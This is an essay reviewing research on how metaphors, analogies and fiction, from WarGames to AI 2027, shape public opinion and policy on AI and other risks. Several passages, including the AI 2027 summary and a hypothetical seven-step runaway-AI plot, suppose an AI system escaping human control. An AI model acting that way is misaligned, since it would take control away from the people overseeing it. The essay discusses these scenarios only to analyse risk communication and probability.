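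Better understanding might not have increased support anyway, because someone who learns that the damage is uncertain and that fossil fuels make life comfortable has learned two facts that count against an expensive policy. Readers in both experiments also felt that the analogy had helped them, whether or not their beliefs had changed, so ratings of helpfulness don't show whether an analogy changed beliefs.

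Raimi and colleagues used medicine, an uncontroversial subject, to explain climate change, one of the most divisive subjects in American politics. Comparing AI with climate change instead uses that divisive subject to explain one on which opinions are less settled. Readers may apply their existing feelings about climate policy to AI, rather than carrying over the relations that structure-mapping theory predicts.

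### War, a race and artificial trees

Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Paul Thibodeau (2017) had participants read a short news article about climate change that described efforts to cut emissions as a war, a race or simply an issue. Those who read about a war saw more urgency and risk than those who read about a race, and said they were more willing to change their own behaviour. A metaphor can therefore affect people's concern and stated intentions without adding to their knowledge of how the climate works. The result doesn't apply directly to AI, where "race" usually means competition between companies or countries rather than a shared effort against the danger.

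Geoengineering is a closer parallel to AI because its worst effects are also speculative. Adam Corner and Nick Pidgeon (2015) gave British participants descriptions of geoengineering, some of which compared the technologies to natural processes. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air, for example, can be presented as "artificial trees". People who read these comparisons supported geoengineering more.

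This analogy reassured people, although resembling a tree doesn't make a machine safe. Readers may have transferred their liking for trees to the machine, which would fit the affect heuristic better than structure-mapping. If people do the same with AI, comparing it to climate change could make AI seem more worrying to those who dread climate change and less worrying to those who think climate change is exaggerated.

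### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real virus or a real wild beast. People wanted to find the source of the virus and stop its spread through vaccines, education and hygiene, but to hunt down the beast and cage or kill it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky predicted that people would favor the corresponding remedies for crime if a writer described it as a virus or a beast.

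In the first of five experiments, 485 students read a report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison and suggested what to do. All of them saw the same statistics, but half read that crime was a beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting it. Those who read the beast version were more likely to suggest catching and jailing criminals, and those who read the virus version were more likely to suggest reducing poverty and improving education. In the second experiment, with 347 people online, changing a single word was enough to affect what people suggested.

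In one of the remaining experiments, people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word. The two groups' suggestions did not differ, so the metaphor had to be about crime to have an effect. In another, a metaphor in the first sentence influenced what people wanted to find out next, but the same metaphor in the last sentence did not. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that readers use an early metaphor to organise the information that follows. People did not seem to notice the metaphor's influence. When the researchers asked which part of the report had influenced them most, they pointed to the crime statistics.

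Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, reported a similar effect when people chose from a list of policies instead of suggesting their own. But Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, found no effect of the metaphor in any of four experiments based on that version.

Steen and colleagues improved the design by adding a neutral report that called crime a "problem", so they could test whether either metaphor had any effect compared with plain language. They also wrote versions without phrases that might reinforce the idea of a beast or a virus, such as "defense systems have weakened". In two of the experiments, people ranked the policies both before and after reading.

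The researchers scored each person from 0 (their two favourite policies were both social reforms) to 2 (both involved enforcement). In the largest experiment, with 1,026 Americans, the average was 1.05 for the beast metaphor, 1.09 for the virus metaphor and 1.10 for the neutral report. The beast score was slightly lower than the virus score, the opposite of what the theory predicts, and the sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a small effect.

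Reading about crime changed people's preferences, whichever word the report used. The average rose from 1.16 before reading to 1.44 afterwards among 253 Dutch participants, and from 0.75 to 1.15 among 259 Americans. The report described a sudden rise in crime, so more police patrols may simply have seemed a sensible response.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) continued the dispute in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. They reported that public opinion about crime had shifted but that the metaphors still influenced people's reasoning, and they stressed the need for up-to-date information about opinion and carefully controlled materials. Even if they are right, campaigners cannot rely on an effect that disappears in four careful experiments.

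One possible explanation Steen and colleagues mention is that metaphors affect people only when they need one to understand the subject. Comparisons could therefore have more influence on views of AI than of crime, since nearly everyone has some idea of what crime is, but few can say how an AI system might escape human control. The crime experiments also suggest that comparisons might influence which remedies people prefer. For example, people who compare AI to carbon emissions may want a treaty with limits, while those who compare it to nuclear weapons may want inspections. Asking people only whether AI needs "more regulation" would not reveal that difference.

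### Headlines about catastrophe

A writer can also change the emphasis of a message without using an analogy. Critics fear that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. They registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

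Depending on their group, participants saw five headlines, with the opening lines of the articles, about AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or AI's benefits. A comparison group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower people's ratings of present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms.

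One result did suggest that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

The University of Zurich's announcement of the results, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, describes people as much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. But the main questions were about what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how significant their impact would be, not about worry. People considered catastrophe less likely than present harms but rated its impact about as high.

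The experiments also can't settle the whole argument about distraction, because critics worry about limited news coverage and legislative time as well as public opinion. A survey respondent can rate both catastrophic risks and present harms as serious, but front-page space or legislative time spent on one is unavailable for the other. Hoes and Gilardi's results show that a few headlines about catastrophe don't make people dismiss present harms, at least in the minutes after reading them.

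### Messages that might make people act

Campaigners usually want people to act, for example by signing a petition or writing to a politician. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would be most likely to make them act. The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

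Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, and the person picked the strongest and the weakest. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can give every message a high score.

On average, jobs ranked first among the themes, children second, and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that it is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

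That conclusion goes further than the method allows. Maximum difference scaling ranks messages against one another, so one has to come last even if they all work. The researchers did not compare people who had read a message with people who had not, and they did not check whether anyone signed a petition. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly chosen message can lower a theme's average a lot. This happened with mental health, where the average was pulled down by a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real.

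A similar caution applies to the success of the messages about jobs. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why messages about existential risk performed poorly: reminders of death make people defensive, people underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of these affects how people respond to messages about AI. Kestin and Soares' Harvard audience is a partial counterexample, but most people see a campaign message for a few seconds without having asked for it.

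*From Catastrophic to Concrete* also uses an environmental analogy, but to plan a campaign rather than to persuade the public. Separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security eventually became a single political cause called "the environment". The paper suggests that worries about jobs, children and mental health could likewise combine into one cause around AI and lead to rules, such as safety testing before release, that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It presents this as a hope, not a prediction.

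Their earlier survey of about 10,000 people in five countries identified a group they call "World Guardians", relatively affluent, progressive people who worry more than average about the climate and tend to distrust AI developers. A comparison with climate change would probably appeal to this group, but 60% of them already think there is too little regulation of AI, which is the view the comparison would be meant to encourage.

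### Writing about AI as if it were a person

People often compare AI to humans without meaning to when they write that a system "thinks" or "decides". Critics say this misleads the public about what AI can do. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* tested that assumption with 718 Americans in the first half of 2026. Each read a seven- or eight-page packet about either chatbot technology or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. Half of the packets used human-like language. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

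Before and after reading, people answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, whether safety tests work and whether it is good for society. The human-like wording made little or no difference. The researchers used a statistical method that can provide evidence for the absence of an effect. The evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

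Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe risks, including a passage suggesting that AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterward, they had a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Surprisingly, it was unclear whether they had become more worried about humans losing control of AI. The small sample and the use of different questions about control before and after reading would have made a change harder to detect.

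The nuclear comparison was one sentence among several pages of warnings, so its effect can't be isolated. The contrast with the other packets is more informative. As in Steen and colleagues' experiments on crime, people responded to what a text was about but not to its figurative language. Both sets of experiments measured opinions right after reading, so they can't rule out that people gradually absorb a metaphor they encounter for years.

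### What a communicator can infer

The table sorts the main results by outcome. The middle column includes judgements of risk, because several researchers asked about those instead of worry. A dash means the main results don't cover that outcome.

| Study | Understanding | Concern or judged risk | Support for policy or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raimi and colleagues: climate change as an illness | Felt helpful; weak effects on beliefs | – | No effect on policy support |
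| Flusberg and colleagues: war or race against climate change | – | More urgency and risk with "war" | More willingness to change behaviour with "war" |
| Corner and Pidgeon: geoengineering as natural | – | – | More support for geoengineering |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky: crime as a beast or virus | – | – | Preferred remedies matched the metaphor |
| Steen and colleagues: the same metaphors | – | – | No effect of the metaphor |
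| Hoes and Gilardi: headlines about AI | – | AI seems more capable of catastrophe; no consistent effect on present harms | – |
| Trippenbach and colleagues: messages about AI | – | – | Jobs and children ranked first, existential risk last |
| *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* | – | Little or no effect of human-like wording | – |

Only Raimi and colleagues set out to measure both understanding and support for policy, and they had too few participants to detect small effects. These experiments therefore have not established that people who understand AI better through an analogy will then support regulation. It would be safer for advocates of regulation to explain the danger and argue for the policy separately.

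How much people like an analogy is also a poor guide to its effect, since readers of the medical passage found it helpful even when it changed almost nothing. The content of a message seems to matter more than its figurative wording, so a campaigner who has a voter's attention for one minute would probably do better to describe a specific harm than to look for a more striking metaphor. Jobs and children are reasonable subjects to start with, but Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that a campaigner can also mention catastrophe without making people dismiss everything else.

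If communicators do compare AI with climate change, they should say which similarity they mean. "AI is the new climate change" leaves readers to decide whether the similarity lies in the science, the politics or the size of the disaster. "As with climate change, each country fears that its rivals will gain if it holds back" specifies one similarity and makes no claim about how likely a catastrophe is.

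Researchers could test these comparisons directly at little cost. They would give several hundred people a passage about the dangers of AI and give other groups the same passage with a comparison to climate change or nuclear war. They would then ask everyone what they understood, how worried they were, how likely they thought a catastrophe was and which policies they wanted. They would also need to record people's politics, because the climate comparison could annoy conservatives and also people on the left, who may feel that it makes climate change seem less important.

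## Officials who acted on fiction

Surveys and experiments average many people's reactions, but a film with no measurable effect on the public could still affect policy if it worried a president. As Good Authority explains, the researchers Daniel and Musgrave think popular fiction gives people "synthetic experiences" that change how they think about politics. Presidents may depend on such experiences too, since they have to prepare for attacks and accidents that have never happened.

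### Reagan and *WarGames*

In *WarGames*, a teenager unwittingly hacks into the computer of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks, and nearly starts a world war. According to *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016), the film opened on 3 June 1983, and President Ronald Reagan watched it the next night at Camp David.

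On 8 June, Reagan met cabinet members and members of Congress at the White House. According to MEL Magazine, which draws on Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, he put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he told them the plot while they tried not to smirk. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think".

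According to an extract from *Dark Territory* on the Barnes & Noble website, Reagan's question led to memos, working groups and studies. On 17 September 1984 he signed a confidential directive called NSDD-145, the first American directive on computer security.

New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls this one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington. West Point's Modern War Institute and the legal website FindLaw tell the same story. But all three rely on Kaplan for the link between the film and the directive, so their agreement adds little evidence for it.

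Reagan learned from *WarGames* about a computer security risk that specialists had been warning about for years. According to FindLaw, a few scientists had raised it since the early days of the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, and American intelligence was already exploiting similar weaknesses in Russia and China. The film's writers had also checked whether their plot was plausible, and learned that NORAD's computers were open to outside telephone lines so that officers could work from home at weekends.

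In this case, a president saw *WarGames* and asked a question, a general answered it, and officials spent fifteen months writing a policy. A case history like this can trace the steps from a film to a decision, but it can't show that the policy would have been different without the film. The specialists might have gotten their directive in 1984 anyway, or a few years later after a real break-in. Most plausibly, *WarGames* made the government act sooner.

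Such cases also cannot show how often fiction influences officials, because presidents watch many films and historians have little reason to write about the ones that had no effect.

### Reagan and *The Day After*

Four months later Reagan watched *The Day After*, the television film about nuclear war whose effect on the public was smaller than expected. It upset him, but he concluded in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October that the country had to do everything it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". He was already building up American nuclear forces for that purpose.

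In his diary entry for 18 November, two days before the broadcast, Reagan called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda. He added that his administration was "going to take it over" and present it as a reason to continue its existing policy. His secretary of state, George Shultz, was due to appear on ABC straight after the film. Gizmodo reads the diary as evidence that Reagan thought the film validated his tough policy towards the Soviet Union.

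In the same entry, Reagan mentions two things that may have made him more cautious. One was a "most sobering" briefing on the military's plan for a nuclear attack, which he had requested in 1981. The other was a conversation with Shultz about new channels to the Soviet government. Reagan thought the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them it had no intention of attacking. He did not credit the film with either idea.

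In 1987 Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. The diary doesn't support tracing the treaty back to his gloomy morning at Camp David. The film clearly affected his feelings, but he used it to defend the policy he already had.

### Clinton and *The Cobra Event*

In Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997), a deranged scientist releases an engineered virus in New York. Crowley reports in *Germs*, a review of a book about biological weapons, that at a social gathering in 1997 a molecular biologist urged President Bill Clinton to read the novel. It scared Clinton, and he began urging other people to read it. Martha Crenshaw, a terrorism scholar quoted in Time, wrote that Clinton met scientists and cabinet members in April 1998 "as a result of having read" it. That year his administration requested about $300 million to stockpile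 antibiotics, expand vaccine research and train local authorities.

Clinton gave his own explanation in January 1999, when two *New York Times* reporters told him they had heard many rumours about how he became interested in the subject (*Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad*, American Presidency Project, 1999). He first listed real attacks, including those on the World Trade Center, the Tokyo subway and Oklahoma City, and then cited the size of the Soviet biological and chemical weapons programmes. He mentioned novels only after that. He found *The Cobra Event* interesting partly because Preston's sources "seemed fairly credible to me". He also said he had received "solid, scientific input", including advice from people working on the human genome.

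The order of Clinton's list proves little, because a president has an obvious reason to stress expert advice and play down a thriller, but the dates are better evidence. In December, Salon (1997) reported that the government had already spent three years and millions of dollars studying such attacks, and had run numerous urban war games, after a cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The novel had only just come out, so it can't have started this work. It may well have made Clinton take a personal interest, which matters when officials compete for money.

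MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) called the new policy "an exaggerated response to a work of science fiction" and quoted C. J. Peters, a leading virologist, as saying of Preston's virus, "No way in hell it would work." The article added that the cult behind the Tokyo attack had also attempted at least nine biological attacks, all of which failed. It argued for spending the money instead on common diseases such as tuberculosis, which had killed about 3 million people in 1997.

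The objection about priorities is stronger than the one about the virus. Even if Preston's virus is impossible, a simpler biological attack could still be a real danger. Clinton's forecast didn't depend on the plot. He told the reporters that Americans shouldn't worry much about an attack in the very near term, but that some group was "highly likely" to use or threaten to use a chemical or biological weapon within a few years. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The letters bore out his general warning, but they don't settle whether the government would have saved more lives by spending the money on tuberculosis.

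### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. That morning, the Associated Press reported that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order*). The film's villain is a rogue AI called "the Entity", which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes.

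The story came from Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who watched the film with Biden. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Reed didn't say that the film led to the order.

Boak and O'Brien describe many other influences on Biden. His science advisers focused on AI at two meetings, and his cabinet discussed it at two more. He saw fake images of himself and his dog, and learned that software could imitate a voice from a three-second recording. These demonstrations led him to make labelling AI-generated material a priority. He also thought the government had acted too late on social media. In June, before the film opened in July, he told people at a meeting about AI in San Francisco to take as long as they needed.

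The anecdote grew quickly. By 1 November, Fortune (2023) was reporting that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. A day later, *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023), on Military.com, reported that a White House official had described Biden's policy as "in part inspired by a viewing" of the film. Neither phrase matches what Reed told the Associated Press.

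Such anecdotes survive because it is more fun to read that a Tom Cruise film frightened a president into action than that he sat through a series of meetings. The story of Clinton and the novel lasted too. *Ted Rall for May 01, 1998* (Rall, 1998) is a cartoon in which Clinton finds the novel "far more frightening than the memo" and his aides slip paperbacks onto his reading list. Decades later, Liptak wrote in *Pathogen induced collapse* that the story had "stuck with" him for years. People tend to remember the film or the book and forget the other causes, so an anecdote's fame does not show how much the fiction mattered.

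### Vance and *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which a small group of forecasters published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and may lose control of the result. It reads like a story but is meant as a detailed forecast. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed one of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, that May. One of the opening questions in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025) is a joke about *The Terminator*: "When will Skynet be fully operational?"

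About a week later, Douthat published an interview with Vice President JD Vance that also covered AI. According to Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, Douthat set existential risk aside when he asked Vance about AI's possible downsides. The two interviews show that a scenario can get close to a senior official within weeks of publication, but they don't show that it changed Vance's mind.

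An official who says he has read *AI 2027* matches the *WarGames* case only if the scenario also led him to ask a question or give an order. There appears to be no documented link of that kind between the scenario and any government decision.

### A film that reassured people

Fiction can also make officials and voters too calm. In February 2013 an asteroid about 17 metres wide exploded over Russia and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. When Congress held hearings the next month, the Republican Representative Bill Posey complained that "a good segment of the population thinks we can just call Bruce Willis", as Courthouse News reported. Willis starred in *Armageddon* (1998), in which a team flies into space to blow up an asteroid before it hits the Earth.

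The Senate Commerce Committee's *Assessing the Risks, Impacts, and Solutions for Space Threats* (2015) contains the transcript of the 20 March hearing. Senator Ted Cruz joked that he was disappointed Willis couldn't testify, and Senator Bill Nelson suggested showing the trailer. Nelson later wondered whether another *Armageddon* would make people take the danger seriously. Cruz replied that Hollywood had probably done more to focus attention on asteroids than a thousand congressional hearings could.

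Joan Johnson-Freese, a professor at the Naval War College, disagreed. She said the film had spread a myth by convincing Americans that if anything went wrong, "people would get in the shuttle and go fix it". The former astronaut Ed Lu explained that with decades of warning, a spacecraft could make an asteroid miss the Earth by changing its speed by about a millimetre per second, but with less than a few years' warning, "right now we have no options". Astronomers had found fewer than 1% of the asteroids just large enough to destroy a city.

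Johnson-Freese relied on her impressions of the public and her students, not on a survey. But the mistake she described is what one might expect from a genre in which the heroes usually avert the disaster. Writing for Breaking Defense (2013) under the heading "Bruce Willis Can't Save Us", she said she still favored Willis taking part because of the attention he would attract.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, later used the hearing to argue that officials should ignore science fiction. ITIF's *Policymakers, Don't Take Your Clues from "Techno-pocalypse" Movies* says that a senator cited *Armageddon* and Johnson-Freese corrected him, but the senators were joking, and she was correcting a belief she attributed to the public. ITIF mainly worries that frightening films will lead to rules that slow down AI, whereas the complaint at the hearing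 was that a film had made people so confident that they wouldn't pay for telescopes.

### Campaigners and their killer robots

Unlike presidents, who usually come across a story by chance, campaigners can choose which stories to use. To study how they did so in the movement to ban autonomous weapons, Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed them at important events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). This kind of research can show how people use fiction in political work, but not whether it brings a treaty closer.

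The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots used films. Carpenter cites two 2014 posts by Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". A new *RoboCop* film had just come out, giving the campaign a topical way to discuss machines that decide whom to shoot.

But opponents could also easily use the images to make the campaigners look excitable. Carpenter noted on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that some people accused the campaign of "Hollywood paranoia". A technology writer at NBC News asked whether "hysteria over the robopocalypse" might hold back machines that could save lives. At one conference the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who supports autonomous weapons, dismissed the campaign's position as "pathos" and "hype". Another expert, Nils Melzer, began his slides with a picture from *Terminator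 2* before promising a more objective approach.

Carpenter observed in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that journalists and independent bloggers, not the campaign groups, were responsible for most of the science fiction framing. The campaigners chose a name that invited the comparison, but they would probably have faced it with a duller name too. Carpenter also noticed that jokes about the films could ease tension in an argument and remind people on opposite sides that they had something in common.

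## Whether fiction should inform risk assessment

Critics want professional risk assessors to avoid using fiction because a story contains almost no information about how likely its events are. Defenders mostly accept this, but reply that assessors have to think of a danger before they can estimate its likelihood, and that stories help them think of dangers.

### Using a film as a historical case

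The best-known critic of using fiction to assess risk is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about advanced AI. Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 write in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* that he coined the title phrase in a 2003 talk. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) complained that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, the first thing people mentioned more than half the time was *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

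His complaint was that these people use the films as if they were historical cases, not that they believe them. Nobody who had watched the *Terminator* films hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the story. But when people hear a proposal to build a very smart AI, they ask whether that led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, much as they might ask whether a policy led to the fall of an Italian city-state. Unlike the fall of a real city-state, a war in a film isn't evidence of how such things happen, because a writer made it up.

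Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. In an argument about whether connecting brains to computers would make people much cleverer, someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had such a connection but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that the example showed only how Vinge had chosen to write him. Yudkowsky allowed that an author's choice might be weak evidence if it reflected what the author expected. The *WarGames* screenwriters, for example, had checked their plot with experts. But the useful information came from the experts, and an assessor could ask them directly.

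He also argued that stories can't express uncertainty, because a novelist has to pick one outcome where a forecaster can assign probabilities to several. To show what a story with probabilities would look like, he wrote a parody in which a hero carries a weapon aboard an alien ship, and the weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%.

His most interesting argument is that most of the effort in forecasting goes into deciding which possibilities deserve attention. He measured evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities still open. A future as specific as that of *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, might take 100 bits to single out. Anyone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* acts as if they already had 98 of those bits and only had to choose among the last four candidates. The numbers are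 only illustrative, but he is right about where the effort goes, and screenwriters choose which future to show for reasons other than forecasting.

The argument is logically sound, but its psychological basis is less certain. Yudkowsky wrote that glimpsing a single word can strongly influence people's probability estimates, and asked how much harm a two-hour film could do. Many well-known experiments on such brief cues have since failed to replicate, and most of the measured effects of films are modest. Some run against the film's message, as when German cinemagoers became less sure of climate change after watching a film about it. An assessor who has seen *The Terminator* might therefore underrate the danger from AI because it resembles the film's plot.

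### Futures that would make dull films

Five years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a related argument in *Existential Risks* (2002). If people's sense of what is realistic came from films, television and novels, they would overestimate the chance of anything that makes a good story and dismiss duller futures as far-fetched. He called this good-story bias. His example of a dull future was humanity's sudden extinction, without warning and with no other civilisation to replace it. Few people would pay to watch that, but it might be much more probable than heroes fighting off robot warriors.

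Bostrom's remedy was to lower estimates for dramatic scenarios and raise them for boring ones. He thought this might increase the total probability of existential catastrophe, though people who dismiss fears about AI as film plots might expect it to do the opposite. An increase would make sense if Boyd's count of film endings is roughly right, because humans win in most films where AI becomes a serious threat, and their survival makes the better story.

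It is hard to know which way to correct for fiction's influence. Bostrom's argument begins with "suppose", and he described research on risk perception as "active but rather messy". Assessors who find a robot uprising plausible because they have seen it in films should lower their estimate of its probability, while those who dismiss anything that resembles a film should raise theirs. Few people know which of these they do, and some probably do both. Yudkowsky (2008) suggested that people also tend to underestimate the risk of extinction for a reason unrelated to fiction, namely that humanity has never been through one.

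Knowing about good-story bias is more useful for finding overlooked scenarios than for correcting estimates, because assessors don't need to know the size of their own bias to search for scenarios. They can ask which ones on their list would make a good film, then look for others that wouldn't.

### When an "if" becomes a "then"

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised ethicists who treat speculative technologies as if they were about to arrive. He described sentences that begin with a technology that might be possible and end with a consequence that needs attention now, by which point people have forgotten that the technology was only a possibility. He was writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement, but his criticism also fits many arguments about AI.

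One of Nordmann's examples is about ageing. It is reasonable to say that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But some enthusiasts drop the "if" and treat anyone who doubts the research as an accomplice to murder, however unlikely it is to succeed. Nordmann thought that ethical concern is scarce and that people waste it on implausible futures.

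Nordmann contrasted speculation about future technologies with the response to global warming. The public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the warming trend was real or highly plausible, and nobody had to assume a scientific breakthrough to believe in it. They then looked for ways to slow it down. In his view, people who speculate about future technologies skip the first stage and expect sceptics to prove them wrong.

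*Ethics, speculation, and values* (Roache, 2008) replied that the complaint about speculation is a red herring. If ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, scientific progress would go without ethical guidance, and some of the most important ethical projects would be ruled out. It argues that people should choose what to work on by how much good it would do, rather than by how current or likely an issue is. An unlikely disaster can be worth preparing for if it is bad enough. This is a good reply, but it makes the probability matter more, because someone still has to judge whether "unlikely" means one in ten or one in a billion.

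Nordmann's judgments about what was incredible have proved only partly right. He mocked the minutes of a workshop on brain implants, which suggested that paralysed patients might communicate at close to the speed of speech by 2020. Those patients had gone from sending 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, or about five letters. Francis Willett and colleagues reported in 2023 that a woman with motor neurone disease had used an implant to communicate at 62 words a minute. That was late, and less than half the speed of ordinary conversation, but far faster than five letters a minute. Nordmann's scepticism about conquering ageing has held up better, since nobody has come near doing it.

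Nordmann also wrote that reasonable extrapolations can be recognised by whether they underpin research that someone is currently funding. This is a better test than how far-fetched an idea sounds. Several large companies now spend heavily on trying to build AI that surpasses people, so by Nordmann's own test, assessors may discuss what would follow if those companies succeed. The test doesn't measure how likely success or disaster is.

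He accepted science fiction as a way for people to think about themselves and objected only when someone presented a story about enhanced humans as foresight. Philosophers learn from Descartes' deceiving demon without believing in it, and he thought people could treat such stories the same way.

### Detail makes a story feel more likely

Adding a detail to a prediction can't make it more probable. An earthquake that causes a flood is one way for a flood to happen, so a flood from any cause must be at least as likely. People who rate the detailed version as more likely commit the conjunction fallacy.

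In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland together with a complete suspension of relations. The averages were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both together, so adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one version, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion.

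Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a secretive importer under police investigation and asked 171 students to rank the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. Half of the students had "killed one of his employees" on their list, and 23% of them ranked it above the possibility that he was a drug addict. For the other half, the researchers added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, and 50% ranked that version above drug addiction. In similar problems, they found that a motive had the most effect when it explained the event well, seemed fairly likely in itself and wouldn't have occurred to people unprompted, which is the kind of motive screenwriters look for.

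The Istanbul result can also support the use of scenarios. The forecasters who considered only a suspension may not have thought of Poland. If so, their estimate was too low, and the scenario would have helped them by describing a possible cause they had missed. The experiment shows that the two averages can't both be right, but not which one was wrong.

Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set limits on its probability. For example, anyone who gives the detailed scenario a probability of 0.47% must give the plain suspension at least that much. But they warned against using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities. They thought this would make people overrate an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps, compared with one that could come about in many unlikely ways.

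### One plot and ten routes

Suppose a film about runaway AI has a plot of seven steps, in which a company builds a very capable system, gives it access to other computers, misses the signs that something is wrong, and so on until the catastrophe. Suppose also that each step has a 70% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. The plot feels plausible as it unfolds because every step is more likely than not, but the chance that all seven happen is 0.7 to the seventh power, or about 8%.

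Even if the particular catastrophe shown in a film is unlikely, the broader class of dangers it belongs to may still be likely. Suppose there are ten independent routes to a catastrophe, each with an 8% chance of happening. The chance of avoiding all ten is about 43%, so the chance that at least one happens is about 57%.

The 58% is not an estimate of the danger from AI. If each route had a 1% chance, the total would be about 10%. Real routes would also overlap, because most require somebody to build a very capable system first. The table shows how much this overlap matters when every step still has a 70% chance.

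| Ten routes of seven steps each | Chance that at least one happens |
|---|---|
| No steps in common | 58% |
| First step in common | 50% |
| First four steps in common | 24% |
| All seven in common (really one route) | 8% |

Ten film scenarios with the same first half therefore add much less to the estimated risk than they seem to. The shared steps are also the best places to intervene, since a safeguard that blocks one of them blocks every scenario that depends on it. An assessor can learn this by comparing several scenarios, but not by asking whether a particular one will come true.

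### Scenarios without probabilities

*Storylines* (2018), by Theodore Shepherd and colleagues, describes a method climate scientists use to study a course of events without assigning it a probability. A storyline is a physically consistent account of how events unfolded or could unfold. For example, scientists might simulate a past storm in a computer model with a warmer ocean to work out how much more rain would fall and which districts would flood. City engineers can then check whether their drains would cope, even if nobody can say how often such a storm will come.

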